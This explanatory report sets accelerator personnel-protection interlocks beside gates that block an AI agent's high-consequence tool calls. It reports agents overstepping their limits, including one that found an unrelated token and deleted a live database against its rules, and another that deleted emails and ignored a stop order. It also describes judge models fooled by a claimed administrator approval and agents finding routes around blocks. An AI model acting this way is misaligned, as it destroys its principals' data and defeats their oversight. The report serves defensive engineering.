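# Safety interlocks for high-consequence AI agent actions: what carries over from particle accelerators

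## What accelerator interlocks do, and what it means to gate an agent's action

A safety interlock is a device or circuit that makes a hazardous action impossible unless stated conditions hold, even if the operator or controller commands it. In a microwave oven, for example, a switch keeps the power off while the door is open, and no button on the panel overrides it. Particle accelerators have far more elaborate interlocks because the beam can kill in less than a second and people regularly work in the tunnels it runs through.

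An AI agent can delete data, move money or operate equipment, sometimes irreversibly. The people responsible for it need a way to prevent such actions that does not rely on the agent's own judgement. Accelerator laboratories have worked on this kind of prevention for decades. This report covers how much of their engineering carries over to AI agents and where the comparison fails.

### The beam and its hazard

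An accelerator drives a beam of charged particles, such as electrons, to high energy along a pipe under vacuum. At CEBAF, the main accelerator of Jefferson Lab in Virginia, a laser frees electrons from a cathode in a device called the gun. Metal cavities fed with radio-frequency (RF) power then accelerate the electrons, and magnets steer them. The beam ends in a dump, a heavily shielded device that absorbs its energy. Jefferson Lab's *Safety Assessment Document* (2025) sets CEBAF's operating envelope at 1.1 megawatts of total beam power.

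The beam becomes dangerous when it hits any material in its path, such as a target placed there on purpose, a magnet that someone has set wrongly, or stray gas molecules in an imperfect vacuum. The *Radiation Safety Systems Technical Basis Document* (2023) from SLAC, a US national accelerator laboratory, calls the radiation released at the instant of these collisions prompt radiation. It consists mainly of photons, neutrons and muons.

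According to Jefferson Lab, one kilowatt of beam, about a thousandth of CEBAF's full power, can give a lethal dose in a fraction of a second to someone within a metre directly downstream of where it strikes. At an electron energy of one gigaelectronvolt, the photon dose rate at that distance is roughly 30 million rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) per hour straight ahead and 5,000 rad per hour to the side. A whole-body dose of about 500 rad, which is usually fatal without treatment, accumulates in about 0.06 seconds straight ahead and about six minutes to the side. Outside CEBAF's tunnel, behind shielding equivalent to some 15 feet of earth, the same beam loss produces at most 0.6 millirem per hour (for photons, one rem corresponds to about one rad). The shielding protects people outside the tunnel, so the remaining problem is to make sure nobody is in it when the beam is on.

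Beam loss is partly self-limiting. A loss of more than about a kilowatt at one spot tends to damage the hardware and spoil the vacuum, so the accelerator can no longer transport beam. But a person nearby may have received a fatal dose before the beam pipe fails.

Switching off the gun is also not enough, because strong RF fields can pull electrons out of the walls of the accelerating cavities and then accelerate them, an effect known as field emission or dark current. Jefferson Lab's calculations and measurements show that this effect alone can produce dose rates above 1,000 rem per hour 30 centimetres from the end of one of its accelerating modules. Making an enclosure safe therefore means dealing with every piece of equipment that can produce energetic particles: the gun, its laser and high-voltage supply, and the RF power sources.

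Once all of that is off, the prompt radiation stops, but material it has made radioactive goes on emitting, as Jefferson Lab's *Chapter 6310 Protection from Ionizing Radiation* notes. Trained staff survey for this activation before others go in. People can usually enter soon after the beam goes off, though how soon depends on what the survey finds. At CEBAF, they can work in one segment of the machine while beam runs in another. Someone standing at the door can't see whether the space is safe to work in or still has lethal radiation, and it can change from one to the other within an hour.

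### Three protection systems and what each protects

SLAC has three separate systems that can stop its beam. *Safeguarding Large Particle Accelerator Research Facility*, by SLAC engineer Tao (2021), summarizes their roles: the personnel protection system (PPS), the oldest of the three, keeps people away from radiation; the beam containment system, which came later, keeps radiation away from people; and the machine protection system protects equipment.

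| System | What it protects | What it monitors | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel protection | People who might be in, or might enter, a beam enclosure | Doors, keys, emergency buttons, the state of the search | Cuts power to the gun and RF, inserts beam stoppers |
| Beam containment | People in occupied areas outside the enclosure | Beam power, beam losses, the condition of safety devices | Closes the laser shutter, stops the RF |
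| Machine protection | Equipment with no role in personnel safety | Much the same beam measurements | Stops the beam or lowers its pulse rate |

Personnel need a containment system as well as thick walls and locked doors, because a stray beam can create dangerous radiation outside the shielding. *LCLS-II Beam Containment System for Radiation Safety*, by Clarke, Bauer and colleagues, describes an accident in SLAC's early history in which a beam of only 30 watts struck the shielding and produced 360 roentgen per hour on the far side of 1.8 metres of concrete. (For photons, a roentgen is close to a rad.) Someone could have been standing there without breaking any rule about doors. Later tests with beams of 165 to 880 kilowatts showed that such beams burn through the materials of stoppers and collimators, the blocks meant to catch the beam, typically within seconds. A containment system therefore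 has to limit the beam's power, limit how much of it goes astray, and shut it off before it destroys those blocks.

The line between beam containment and machine protection is harder to draw, since both prevent a beam from wrecking hardware and use similar instruments. SLAC draws it by asking what happens to people if the hardware fails. If a device has a safety function, such as a stopper with a work area behind it, beam containment must protect it. If destroying the device would cause no notable rise in radiation where people are, machine protection is enough, with less redundancy and looser administrative control. An expensive magnet can therefore need only machine protection, while a plain metal block can need beam containment. Jefferson Lab likewise separates machine protection from its personnel safety system.

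Most of what follows concerns personnel protection, the system with the closest bearing on whether a dangerous action may start at all.

### Sensor, logic, shutoff device

An interlock has three kinds of parts. Sensors report conditions, such as whether a door is closed. Logic, which safety engineers often call the logic solver, combines the reports and determines whether the hazard may be on. A shutoff device, often called the final element, removes the hazard when the logic requires it.

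One of SLAC's simpler interlocks, described in *Safety Integrity Level (SIL) Verification for SLAC Radiation Safety System* by Tao, Carrone and colleagues, shows all three. In the experimental rooms that receive X-rays from the accelerator, the sensor is an emergency-off button on the wall, and the logic is a safety controller, a small industrial computer built for safety functions. When someone presses the button, the controller cuts the current to two solenoid valves, and two beam stoppers drop into the path of the beam under their own weight.

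Other interlocks have the same arrangement but use different parts. Sensors include switches on doors and gates, key banks that detect a missing key, and radiation detectors in places where people work. Shutoff devices include relays and contactors that disconnect power supplies. SLAC uses "stopper" for anything that keeps beam out of an area, including a block of metal, a bending magnet, or the gun itself. Door switches and stoppers are among SLAC's credited controls, which it has judged essential in its safety analysis and may not operate without.

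Between the logic and the hazard runs a permit, a signal that must be continuously present for the hazard to be on. The automatic removal of a permit is a trip. A permit only allows; it does not command. In the paper of the same title as his talk (2022), Tao lists what has to be true before the western third of SLAC's linear accelerator receives one:

- the controllers for all three of its zones report that people have searched the zone and secured it;
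- the areas downstream, where the beam could also arrive, report the same;
- the monitors that detect escaping beam report no fault, and report that they are themselves working;
- no other safety system, such as the one that watches for a lack of oxygen, is calling for a shutdown.

When all of these conditions are met, the permit lets operators close the circuit breakers that feed the RF amplifiers. Operators still have to close the breakers themselves and run the accelerator through its ordinary controls. The same logic also controls the doors, releasing keys and latches only after it receives confirmation that the stoppers are in and the other interlocked hazards are off.

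Operators also use the ordinary controls to turn the beam off at the end of a shift. SLAC prohibits using the PPS for routine shutdown, so a trip during operation is a sign that something else has already gone wrong.

On one of SLAC's accelerators, the interlock logic responds to an opened gate within about 10 to 100 milliseconds, but the stoppers and large electrical contactors can take up to seven seconds more. That is much too long for someone next to a point where a kilowatt of beam is striking metal. The trip helps a person who has just opened an outer door and still has a shielded, winding passage between them and the beam. A person already beside the beamline has to be protected earlier, by logic that withholds the permit until the area is clear. SLAC's general policy is likewise to prefer controls that prevent a hazard to controls that react to one.

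### Agents, tool calls and gates

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools which act on other systems. The model at its centre, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text. It cannot by itself open a file or send a payment. Software around the model supplies that ability, in a loop:

1. The software gives the model a task and a description of the available tools, for instance one that runs commands on a database.
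2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details, such as the exact database command to run.
3. The software carries out the request, using whatever passwords and access rights the agent's owner has provided.
4. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces its next call, or a final answer.

A task may take a few turns of this loop or many thousands, often with no person reading along.

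Steps 2 and 3 are separate events, and a gate is a mechanism between them, outside the model, that determines whether a proposed tool call is carried out. A gate might be a program that inspects each call and rejects certain kinds, a database account without permission to delete, or a rule that holds a call until a named person approves it. It needs information about the call and the state of the systems involved, a rule to apply to that information, and a way to keep the call from running. A log that records the call, or an alarm that goes off afterwards, is not a gate because it can't keep the call from running.

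Instructions and training are not gates either. A company can write "never delete customer records" into the agent's task description, and the model's developer can train it to be careful. These measures make a bad request less likely, but they don't affect what happens once the model has made one.

Few tool calls justify a slow or expensive gate. An action is high-consequence if its harm would be both severe and hard or impossible to undo. An email with a typing error cannot be recalled, but it does little damage. Shutting down a company's website does real damage, but someone can usually restart it in minutes. A large payment to a fraudster's account meets both conditions, as does a command that makes a pump run until it destroys itself. The wording of a call often doesn't show how much harm it would do. A command that deletes a table is harmless in a test copy of a database, but the same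 command may end a business if it is sent to the live one.

### The running example

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its customer database, which holds names, orders, payment histories and support records. The web shop, the billing system and the support staff read from and write to the database throughout the day. The agent merges duplicate entries, speeds up slow queries, archives closed accounts and changes table structures when the developers need a new field.

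The agent needs broad permissions to make structural changes, so the company has given it an administrator's account. That account can also delete the whole database, and it can access the company's backup storage because checking the backups is one of the agent's jobs. Together, these permissions let the agent destroy every copy of the customer records, which nobody intended.

At first, the only protection is an instruction telling the agent to ask before deleting anything important. This could fail in several ways. The agent might mistake the live database for a test copy, or interpret "clear out the old customer data" more broadly than its author meant. It might treat text that a customer typed into a support form as an instruction. Or it might conclude that the quickest way to repair a damaged database is to delete and rebuild it. In each case, the result is a single well-formed tool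 call from an account that has permission to make it. The company will add protective steps one at a time, each taken from a part of the accelerator's protection.

One difference is that an accelerator interlock protects people who want its protection. They may be hurried, tired or mistaken about whether the beam is on, but the designers can count on them not wanting to be irradiated. SLAC requires its designers to guard the PPS against "inadvertent" tampering. According to SLAC's 1996 description of an earlier PPS, a determined person could easily get through the entry doors, since each had an emergency opening mechanism. Using that mechanism with the beam on would shut the accelerator off at once, so the doors did not have to keep such a person out.

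The customers and the company want the protection, but the gate restrains the agent, which may be partway through a task that the gate is blocking and can try something else.

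## Deciding which actions to interlock and finding every route to them

The company first has to decide which of its agent's actions need a gate. Accelerator laboratories face a similar choice. Their tunnels also contain lasers, high voltages and liquid helium, and building and testing an interlock for every hazard would take more effort than most hazards warrant. The laboratories choose using a written hazard analysis, and much of that method would work for an agent.

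### From a list of hazards to a safety envelope

The US Department of Energy's *Safety of Accelerators* (2026), also known as Order 420.2E, sets out the method for laboratories that run accelerators for the department. The department approved the order on 5 August 2026 to replace a 2022 version. Simple machines with only local hazards are exempt from most of it. For any other machine, the laboratory takes four steps before routine operation:

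1. It lists the hazards and separates those specific to accelerators from those that ordinary workplace safety programmes already cover. An ordinary hazard stays in the analysis if it could start or worsen an accelerator accident.
2. It assesses each accelerator-specific risk twice, first without controls and then with them.
3. It picks out the credited controls, those essential for protecting workers, the public and the environment.
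4. It writes those controls, and the limits on operation, into a safety envelope that the department has to approve.

For the second step, Jefferson Lab rates the consequence and yearly probability of the worst credible event of each kind. In one event, a 900-kilowatt beam enters an area where people are working and strikes something thick. An operator's mistake, a failed magnet supply or a fault in the control system could cause this. The people there would have little or no warning, and the beam would last about two seconds before it burned through the beam pipe. Several people could receive more than 450 rad.

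Without controls, the lab puts the probability of this event between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 per year and rates the risk unacceptable. It then credits three controls: interlocks on access, interlocks that keep beam out of occupied segments, and a minimum number of qualified operators. With these in place, the probability falls to between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year, and the risk becomes tolerable. The controls make the event between 100 and 100,000 times rarer, but the consequence rating stays at the highest level because the beam would still kill anyone it reached.

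These figures are bands that experts chose, and the lab doesn't present them as measurements. It notes that no standard method exists for comparing the risks of fundamentally different hazards, so it compares their immediate effects on the body. A dose above 450 rad, for example, gets the same rating as air with less than 8% oxygen. The "uncontrolled" case still assumes that the concrete, the earth cover and the bends in the tunnels are in place.

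A hazard needs a credited control only if its risk would be unacceptable without one, so an accelerator can have interlocks that are not credited controls. For example, an open waveguide, the metal duct that carries RF power, could burn a worker's hands or cause cataracts, but the lab rates that risk tolerable even without controls. A pressure sensor still shuts off the RF when a duct is open. The lab calls this defence in depth, meaning useful extra protection, and doesn't list it in the envelope.

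Once the envelope is approved, the laboratory must immediately stop any activity that violates it and leave the equipment in a safe and stable condition. The same applies when someone discovers an existing violation. If the department ordered the shutdown, the laboratory can't restart until the department's local manager agrees, so the people who want the beam back can't make that decision alone.

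### Seventeen controls for two accelerators

Jefferson Lab's *CEBAF-LERF Accelerator Safety Envelope* (2025), written under the previous version of the order, covers CEBAF and a smaller accelerator on the same site. It has 17 credited controls.

| Kind | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 5 | Permanent shielding; movable shielding; the buildings around the beam dumps' cooling systems; flow restrictors on nitrogen lines; vents and doorways that slow the spread of helium |
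| Active | 3 | Access interlocks; interlocks that keep beam out of occupied segments; oxygen monitoring |
| Administrative | 9 | Locked doors and barriers; safety review of experiments; seven rules on minimum staffing |

Only two of the 17 are interlocks against the beam. The lab relies on both in the 900-kilowatt case and in the case where someone gets into the CEBAF tunnel during operation. It prefers passive controls where they are sufficient, uses active ones where conditions are more complex, and turns to administrative ones last.

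Each entry specifies when the control has to be in place, and some also set how often staff must check it. Seven of the 17 list acceptable substitutes for the control. The access interlocks, for instance, must be certified every year, and if they are out of service, locked doors or fences can replace them. An overdue check or running beam with one operator too few violates the envelope, even if no one is exposed to radiation. After a violation, Jefferson Lab stops beam delivery in every segment that the control serves, which may be the whole accelerator.

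### Why a few shutoff devices are enough

A few interlocks can be enough because a beam needs a source of particles, power to accelerate them, and a clear path to the place where they do harm. Operators and software can set an accelerator wrongly in many ways, but none of these mistakes can send beam into a room if one of the three is missing. Designers therefore only have to interlock the source, the power and the path, without predicting the mistakes.

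Under the envelope, some of these are interchangeable. On the smaller accelerator, a reduced crew may run the RF system alone if staff have locked out either the gun's high-voltage supply or a valve in the beam's path. For an occupied segment of CEBAF, the lab requires at least three measures against stray beam that use at least two different technologies, such as a solid block and a steering magnet.

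RF power can also produce electrons without the gun, through field emission. Jefferson Lab therefore applies the same radiation controls whenever high-power RF equipment can run, even with the gun off. Two of its test facilities, which have no gun, now count as accelerators for this reason. An analysis that considered only beams from the gun would have missed them.

Physics is less useful for finding the ways radiation can get out. Cables, RF ducts, survey instruments and ventilation all need holes in the shielding, and the lab has to examine these one by one. One helium vent has a direct line of sight to the beamline. A one-kilowatt beam loss nearby could produce 6.7 rem per hour beside the vent, about 11,000 times the rate behind the ordinary shielding, so the lab keeps people away with a locked or bolted barrier. The lab completed its first hazard analysis for operating CEBAF in 1993,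 but it didn't add another helium vent to the hazard assessment until a 2014 revision, after staff had raised it as an unreviewed safety issue.

### Sorting an agent's actions

An agent's owner can start the same way, by listing harmful effects and asking whether anyone could undo them. For the company with the customer database, part of the list might look like this:

| Action | Worst effect of a mistake | Can the company undo it? | Gate needed? |
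|---|---|---|---|
| Add an index to speed up a query | The web shop slows down | Yes, within minutes | No |
| Merge duplicate customers | Orders appear under the wrong name | Yes, if it keeps the originals | No |
| Remove a column from a table | One kind of data is lost | Only from a backup | Yes, unless a tested backup exists |
| Send customer records outside the company | Private data becomes public | No | Yes |
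| Delete the database and its backups | The business may close | No | Yes |

The company should rate these risks without counting the instruction to ask before deleting anything, because that instruction might fail. It can count protection that the agent can't change, much as Jefferson Lab counts its concrete shielding. A copy of the data in an account the agent can't enter would qualify. The company's current backups don't qualify, because the agent can access them.

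The company also should not rely on someone noticing in time. When Jefferson Lab assigns a probability to an event, it considers whether people could recognize and escape the event or whether it would come without warning. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so having a person read its log once an hour does not protect against that.

The risk also depends on how many calls the agent makes. If it makes 1,000 a day and one call in a million is a disastrous mistake, then over a year's 365,000 calls there is about a 31% chance of at least one disaster, which falls in the highest of Jefferson Lab's probability bands. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating its own. But a company can usually tell which losses it couldn't survive, so it can start with those.

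In one respect, the company's job is easier than the laboratory's, because a company can often make a harmful action reversible, whereas the interlocks don't change the consequence of a beam strike. If the storage system keeps deleted data for a few days, a wrong deletion becomes an inconvenience. Making an action reversible resembles a passive control because it works even if nothing recognizes the bad call, and the company should consider it before building a gate.

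### Listing every credential and interface

For each effect that remains, the company works backwards to everything that could produce it. It needs to list the interfaces, the places where a system accepts commands, and the credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that those interfaces accept. The permanent loss of customer records has at least five routes:

| Route | Interface | Credential |
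|---|---|---|
| Delete the tables | Database server | The agent's administrator account |
| Overwrite every row with a faulty update | Database server | The same account |
| Delete the disk volume that holds the database | Hosting provider's website or API | A provider login or token |
| Erase the backups, then damage the live copy | Backup storage, then the database server | The agent's backup access and administrator account |
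| Edit a script that another system runs later | Code repository | That other system's own account |

An API is an interface through which programs send requests to a service. A rule that blocks the word "delete" would miss the second route. The fifth route doesn't require the agent to have a database credential, because another system does the damage for it.

The gate now needs to provide what computer security calls complete mediation, meaning that every attempt at a protected action must pass through the check, whichever route it takes. Removing routes, for example by deleting unused tokens, brings the system closer to this. So does putting the gate where several routes meet. The five routes above end at three places: the database server, the hosting provider and the backup storage. A check at the hosting provider, just before it deletes a volume, covers every program and every token that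 could be used to request the deletion.

A check on the agent's own tools is weaker if one of them is a general command line. The check may block the database tool's delete function while the agent uses the command line to send an equivalent request straight to the provider. Physics also doesn't limit the number of routes, so a provider can add a new one in a software update without the company noticing.

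### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted PocketOS's database through a route the company hadn't listed. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider.

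To do this, the agent searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes, which Crane says the company didn't know. The agent sent a single request that deleted the live database within nine seconds. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

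In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found an account-scoped token, the broadest kind, on the user's machine, and that this token had far more authority than the work required. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower one. Crane maintains that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. These narrower tokens limit where the holder can act. Abdelwahab doesn't mention a stored token that could manage domains but not delete volumes.

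Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake, but only on one route. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The older API route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Jefferson Lab avoids such a gap by monitoring every way into a tunnel, including exit stairs, service lifts and crane hatches. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and also delays the deletion of backups.

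PocketOS at first had to restore a three-month-old backup and rebuild later bookings from payment records and emails. Railway, which keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, later recovered the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) says this happened two days after the deletion.

To discover what this token allowed, PocketOS would have had to search every file the agent could read and check what each token could do. A list of the credentials it had given the agent for the task would have omitted this token, and a list of tokens by purpose would not have helped, because everyone thought of this one as a token for domains. Crane concludes that enforcement belongs in the provider's API, its token system and the code that carries out deletions. A capable agent may look for other routes when one is blocked.

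When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But if this one is right, a gate could have caught the mistake simply by checking the provider's records to see whether the volume was in live use.

### What a gate can test

A door switch detects whether a door is closed. The switch can break, but nobody has to interpret what "closed" means. Some conditions on tool calls are equally definite, such as whether a volume is on the list of live volumes or whether today's payments to one recipient exceed a limit. But a person or a model has to judge whether a message is harmful, and will sometimes be wrong even when nothing has broken.

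Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, builds a mathematical theory on this distinction. It considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list;
- never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day;
- send nothing more once the user has withdrawn access.

A program with reliable records can check the last two exactly, but the first depends on someone's fallible judgment about what counts as personal information.

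Ray proves exactly which rules a gate can enforce perfectly. A perfect gate blocks every violation and never interferes with a sequence of actions that obeys the rule. This is possible only if every violation happens at a definite moment, so that the gate can refuse the action that would break the rule. The gate must also be able to track whatever the rule depends on, such as a running total.

No such gate can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the payment is requested, the confirmation may still follow, so the rule gives no grounds for blocking the payment. If the confirmation never arrives, the gate can't reverse the payment. The company would have to require the confirmation before the payment instead. Accelerator permits already work this way, requiring a search of the tunnel before the beam can be turned on.

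Rules can also become too complicated to analyse. Suppose a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, and rules can test whether a counter is at zero. Ray shows that no program can then work out, for every set of rules, whether the rules would ever block anything. A program can answer this question, though perhaps slowly, if counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed limit. That simpler language can still express spending caps, quotas and withdrawn access.

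A gate that relies on a fallible judge generally cannot enforce a rule perfectly. The judge scores each call, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the gate misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless calls. The information available about a call limits how good this trade-off can be, and combining judges that use the same information cannot overcome that limit.

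Even a small error rate adds up over repeated attempts. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, and an agent attempts H violations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, that is 64%. The formula assumes the misses are independent, which they wouldn't be if the agent kept repeating the same call.

An owner can use a set of known violations to set the threshold so that the expected risk stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the known ones, and sometimes only blocking everything meets the limit. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions. With a 5% limit on missed violations, every judge blocked everything. With a 10% limit, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

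The judges were also easy to mislead. Adding a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in that test. This matters for the company's agent because it reads text that customers type into support forms.

Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. Two agents may behave identically without a gate, yet after a block one stops and the other proposes a new violation, so tests without the gate can't tell them apart. Ray therefore ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a judge in place. The judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. The judge had three billion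 parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A stronger model might do much better, but its blocks would still affect what the agent does next.

The proofs about exact rules assume that the gate receives correct facts and that every action passes through it. If the list of live volumes is outdated, the first assumption fails, and the gate applies its rule correctly to wrong facts. A forgotten token breaks the second assumption because it lets an action bypass the gate.

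The company can often replace a question of judgement with a stricter, exact rule. For example, the gate can refuse any email from the agent to an address that isn't on the approved list, instead of checking whether the email contains personal information. This blocks some harmless messages but requires no judgement. Accelerator interlocks similarly shut off the beam when someone opens a tunnel door, whether or not that person would be hurt. For deletions, the gate could require that the target is not on the list of live systems, or that a named person has approved that exact command.

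## Keeping the interlock independent of the system it restrains

A rule that protects live databases is little use if the agent can rewrite it, switch it off or bypass it. Accelerator designers face the same problem with their control systems. An accelerator's control software adjusts many magnets and power supplies, and staff keep changing it. An interlock inside that software would share its faults, so laboratories build the interlock as a separate system.

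### From soldered relays to safety controllers

For decades these systems were hardwired, with relays and wires carrying out the logic instead of a program. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed while current flows through its coil. To keep the beam off unless two doors are shut, a designer can route the coil's current through a contact on each door, so that opening either door cuts the current and the relay shuts off the beam. Because the logic is in the wiring, nobody can change it by sending a command. Someone has to open a cabinet and rewire it.

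SLAC's older interlocks used soldered relays in custom-built chassis, as Tao describes. A 17-milliamp current ran in a loop through the chassis in an area, and any chassis that detected a fault broke the loop. One kind of loop showed whether the area was secure enough to turn the hazards on, and another showed whether the radiation sources were off, so that people could go in.

SLAC has since replaced many of these chassis with safety controllers, mainly to lower lifetime costs and improve reliability. Its accelerator is two miles long, and cables from every device to the control rooms were expensive and hard to alter. The controllers can sit near the devices and communicate over a dedicated fibre-optic ring. They also make faults easier to find, because a controller with a separate wire from each device can show which device has a problem, while a broken loop shows only that something in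 the area is wrong. The laboratory now has more than 50 sets of redundant safety controllers.

But a safety controller is still a computer, and its rule is a program that can contain errors and that someone can change. SLAC buys controllers certified for safety applications, but the certificate doesn't cover mistakes in the programs SLAC's engineers write for them. Safety therefore depends heavily on what the laboratory connects to the controllers.

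### One access controller and two safety controllers

A typical SLAC zone has three controllers. The access controller runs the search procedure, releases keys, works the magnetic door locks and operates the lights and sounds that warn people to leave. The other two, Chain A and Chain B, are safety controllers. Each independently monitors inputs such as door switches and radiation detectors, and grants or withdraws the permits for the stoppers and the RF. The two chains are cross-linked, so if a fault reaches only Chain A, both controllers turn off their outputs. Staff disable the cross-link during tests to trace a fault to one chain.

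Operators run the accelerator through EPICS, a software system common at accelerator laboratories. The safety controllers connect to EPICS only through the access controller, which passes information across. Tao calls this an air gap against cyberattacks, but strictly it is a bridge because data still crosses it. An intruder on the control network would first have to get through the access controller and then be limited to the messages that the safety controllers accept from it.

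Bong and Carrone (2009), in *Linac Coherent Light Source Personnel Protection System Architecture*, give another reason for the separation: the safety functions have to work even when the control system doesn't. At that X-ray laser, a different engineer programmed each redundant controller to provide some defence against coding errors. This helps less if both engineers work from the same faulty specification, and a single cause can still disable both controllers.

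The access controller also meets a lower standard. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), numbered 1 to 4, for how reliable a safety function must be. SLAC usually assigns no SIL to access functions because people don't depend on them alone. If a magnetic lock fails and someone opens the door, the door switch still trips the beam.

SLAC does count the access functions in its risk analysis. Working locks reduce how often people open doors at the wrong time, and warnings reduce how often someone is left inside and needs the emergency button. The safety controllers then have to act less often, so SLAC can accept a lower SIL for them. Tao and colleagues describe one exception, where another safety system, such as oxygen monitoring, relies on access control as a layer of protection. SLAC can then treat that layer as SIL 1, but only if SLAC strictly controls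 changes to it.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a medical accelerator built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its software took over much of the work of hardware interlocks. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which drew on lawsuits and government records, the earlier Therac-20 was based on a machine that hospitals had used without a computer. The Therac-20 kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and its computer only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware interlocks.

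Hospitals installed 11 of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rad. One patient in Tyler, Texas, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rad in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across, and died five months later.

The Therac-25 used a turntable to move equipment into the beam. For electron treatment, the turntable brought in magnets that spread the beam to a safe concentration. For X-rays, it brought in a target and a filter, and the accelerator ran at about 100 times the current used for electrons because the filter absorbed so much. If the machine used the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron position, a dangerous beam reached the patient. Other machines of this type had electromechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software checks in place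 of many of them.

In Tyler, the accident happened as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, and the program started setting the machine's magnets for X-ray treatment, which took about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds, she moved the cursor back and changed the "x" to "e" for electrons.
3. The program was supposed to look for edits during this time. But it cleared the flag for this check after the first of several magnets, so it missed her change.
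4. Another part of the program did pick up the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed a dose far below the prescription because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors. The operator was used to harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. Three weeks later, the same error killed a second patient at the same hospital.

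The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients on the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that new students kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers on a Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. He found that their unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the error. The machine's independent circuits then kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

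AECL's safety analysis had excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch and claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as a reason they hadn't suspected the machine when a patient developed burns.

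In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked AECL to install an independent check of the turntable's position. AECL didn't do so then, and four of the six overdoses came after the request. In February 1987, US regulators concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe and called for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of excessive energy and current, which protects the patient from many undiscovered software errors.

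Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. SLAC's programmable controllers are compatible with this because SLAC runs the interlocks and the accelerator on different computers, whereas the Therac-25 handled treatment and most of its safety checks in one program on one computer. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so hardware is not automatically independent either.

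### What the agent could alter

The company could put a limit on its agent in five places, in order of increasing independence:

| Where the limit is | What the agent could still alter |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Whether it obeys, and sometimes whether the instruction stays in its memory |
| A second model that judges each call | Much of the text that the judge reads |
| Fixed rules in the agent's own process | The rules and the program that applies them, if it can edit files or run commands |
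| A separate service with the only credential | Its own request, and any records the service uses that it can edit |
| Separate hardware | Only the conditions that the hardware measures |

The first of these is the company's only protection so far, and it is not a gate. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, relied on the same protection in February 2026. Yue asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and there the agent began deleting emails. The software appears to have dropped the instruction when it compressed the agent's memory to make room.

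Yue told the agent to stop, but it continued. Yue couldn't halt it by phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The stop command went to the same agent that had lost the original instruction. To avoid this problem, an accelerator's emergency-off button has its own path to the shutoff device.

### How often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed what a user has authorized. It expands 44 real cases into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that the user did not authorize. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there from the user's account. The test environment leaves the unauthorized action technically possible, because the aim is to see whether the agent restrains itself.

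The experiment covered four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. Overall, it was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

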